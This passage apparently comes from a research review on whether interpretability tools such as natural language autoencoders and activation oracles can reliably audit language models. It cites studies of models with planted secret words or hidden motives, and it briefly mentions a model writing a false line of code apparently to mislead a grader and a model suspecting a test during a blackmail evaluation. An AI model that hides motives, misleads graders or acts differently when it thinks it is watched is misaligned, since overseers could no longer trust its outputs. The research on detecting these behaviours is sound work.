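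Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a version of Šekrst and Geld's distinction on an autoencoder released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï scored each description by how closely the activation reconstructed from it matched the true one. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own description scored higher than a description of some other activation. Denamganaï then altered a single claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions only 60% of the time. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, ran from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Even if the true rate is 60%, when two descriptions seem equally likely beforehand, a better score raises the probability of the favoured one only from 50% to 60%.

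A light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased the reconstruction's error by 1.78 degrees, while changing one claim to a false one increased it by only 0.06 degrees on average. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation before either change.

Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, which is a serious weakness in the study. Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from the released autoencoder for this same model to be unsupported or contradicted. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which makes the 60% figure hard to interpret. The angles are more informative, because they show that the score barely changes when one claim is altered, whichever version is right. Denamganaï also altered only claims about the conversation, which anyone could read. The study did not cover claims about the model's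 plans or intentions, because no one knows the correct answers for those.

### Activation oracles and secret words

Activation oracles, unlike autoencoders, let the reader ask a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on about a million examples that pair activations with text tasks, including answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and predicting the words before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about one word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

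The word never appears in the text, so a correct answer has to draw on the activations, and the researchers can check every answer because they chose the word. In a real audit, the oracle's user has no known answer to check against and can't assume that a correct answer draws on the activations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little information.

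An oracle would still be useful if there were a way to tell which of its answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways to do this on four oracles, using the secret words and 6,000 samples for each method. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number did not help. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right on only 22% of samples, and another stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong.

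It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. In one case the oracle gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, while the repeated samples agreed 75% of the time on the right one and 10% on the wrong one. Scoring a list of the 20 possible words worked better still and raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%, so the oracles often had more information about the word than their free answers showed.

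An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of 20 candidates, so they can't use the best method in the case that matters most. Checking whether samples agree needs no list, but the samples all come from the same oracle, and a consistent bias in it will make them agree even when they are wrong. Torrielli and colleagues had to know the words to show that agreement tracks accuracy. Similarly, people learned from cases with known answers that repetition of a claim in an autoencoder's descriptions is a sign of reliability. Using either sign elsewhere assumes that the unknown cases are similar.

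### Which claims had an independent check

These reports differ most in whether anyone could have discovered that the explanation was wrong without relying on the explanation itself or the method that produced it.

| Claim | Independent check | What the check does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Three measurements nearly determine a knot's signature | Retraining on those three, then a proved theorem | How the first network made its predictions |
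| Faulty examples caused the language switch | The examples were in the training data | Whether the model took users for native speakers of other languages |
| The model relied on its own sum and not the tool's | A circuit graph | Whether it registered a deception |
| The model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" | The model's output after an edit | Why the edit failed about half the time |
| The altered model was exploiting reward-model biases | Researchers had planted the motive | Whether the method finds motives that nobody planted |
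| The false line of code was meant to mislead a grader | None for that transcript | The purpose of the line |
| The model suspected a test | Three manipulations, for the existence of some relevant state | Whether that state is a belief |

The checks differ in how independent they are. The proof does not depend on the network. The circuit graph comes from a replacement model that has its own errors, though these are unlikely to match the verbalizer's. The rhyme edit passes through the reconstructor, which trained alongside the verbalizer, but the result is the target model's own output, which neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor had learned to control.

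Some of the missing checks are possible. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it, and testing a sample of the claims about what a state does with edits like the one in the rhyme experiment. For evaluation awareness, a researcher could change "this is a test" to "this is a real request" in the descriptions, add the resulting vector during the blackmail test, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it did, and edits of similar size on other subjects had no such effect, the state would matter for safety even if no one could show that it was a belief.
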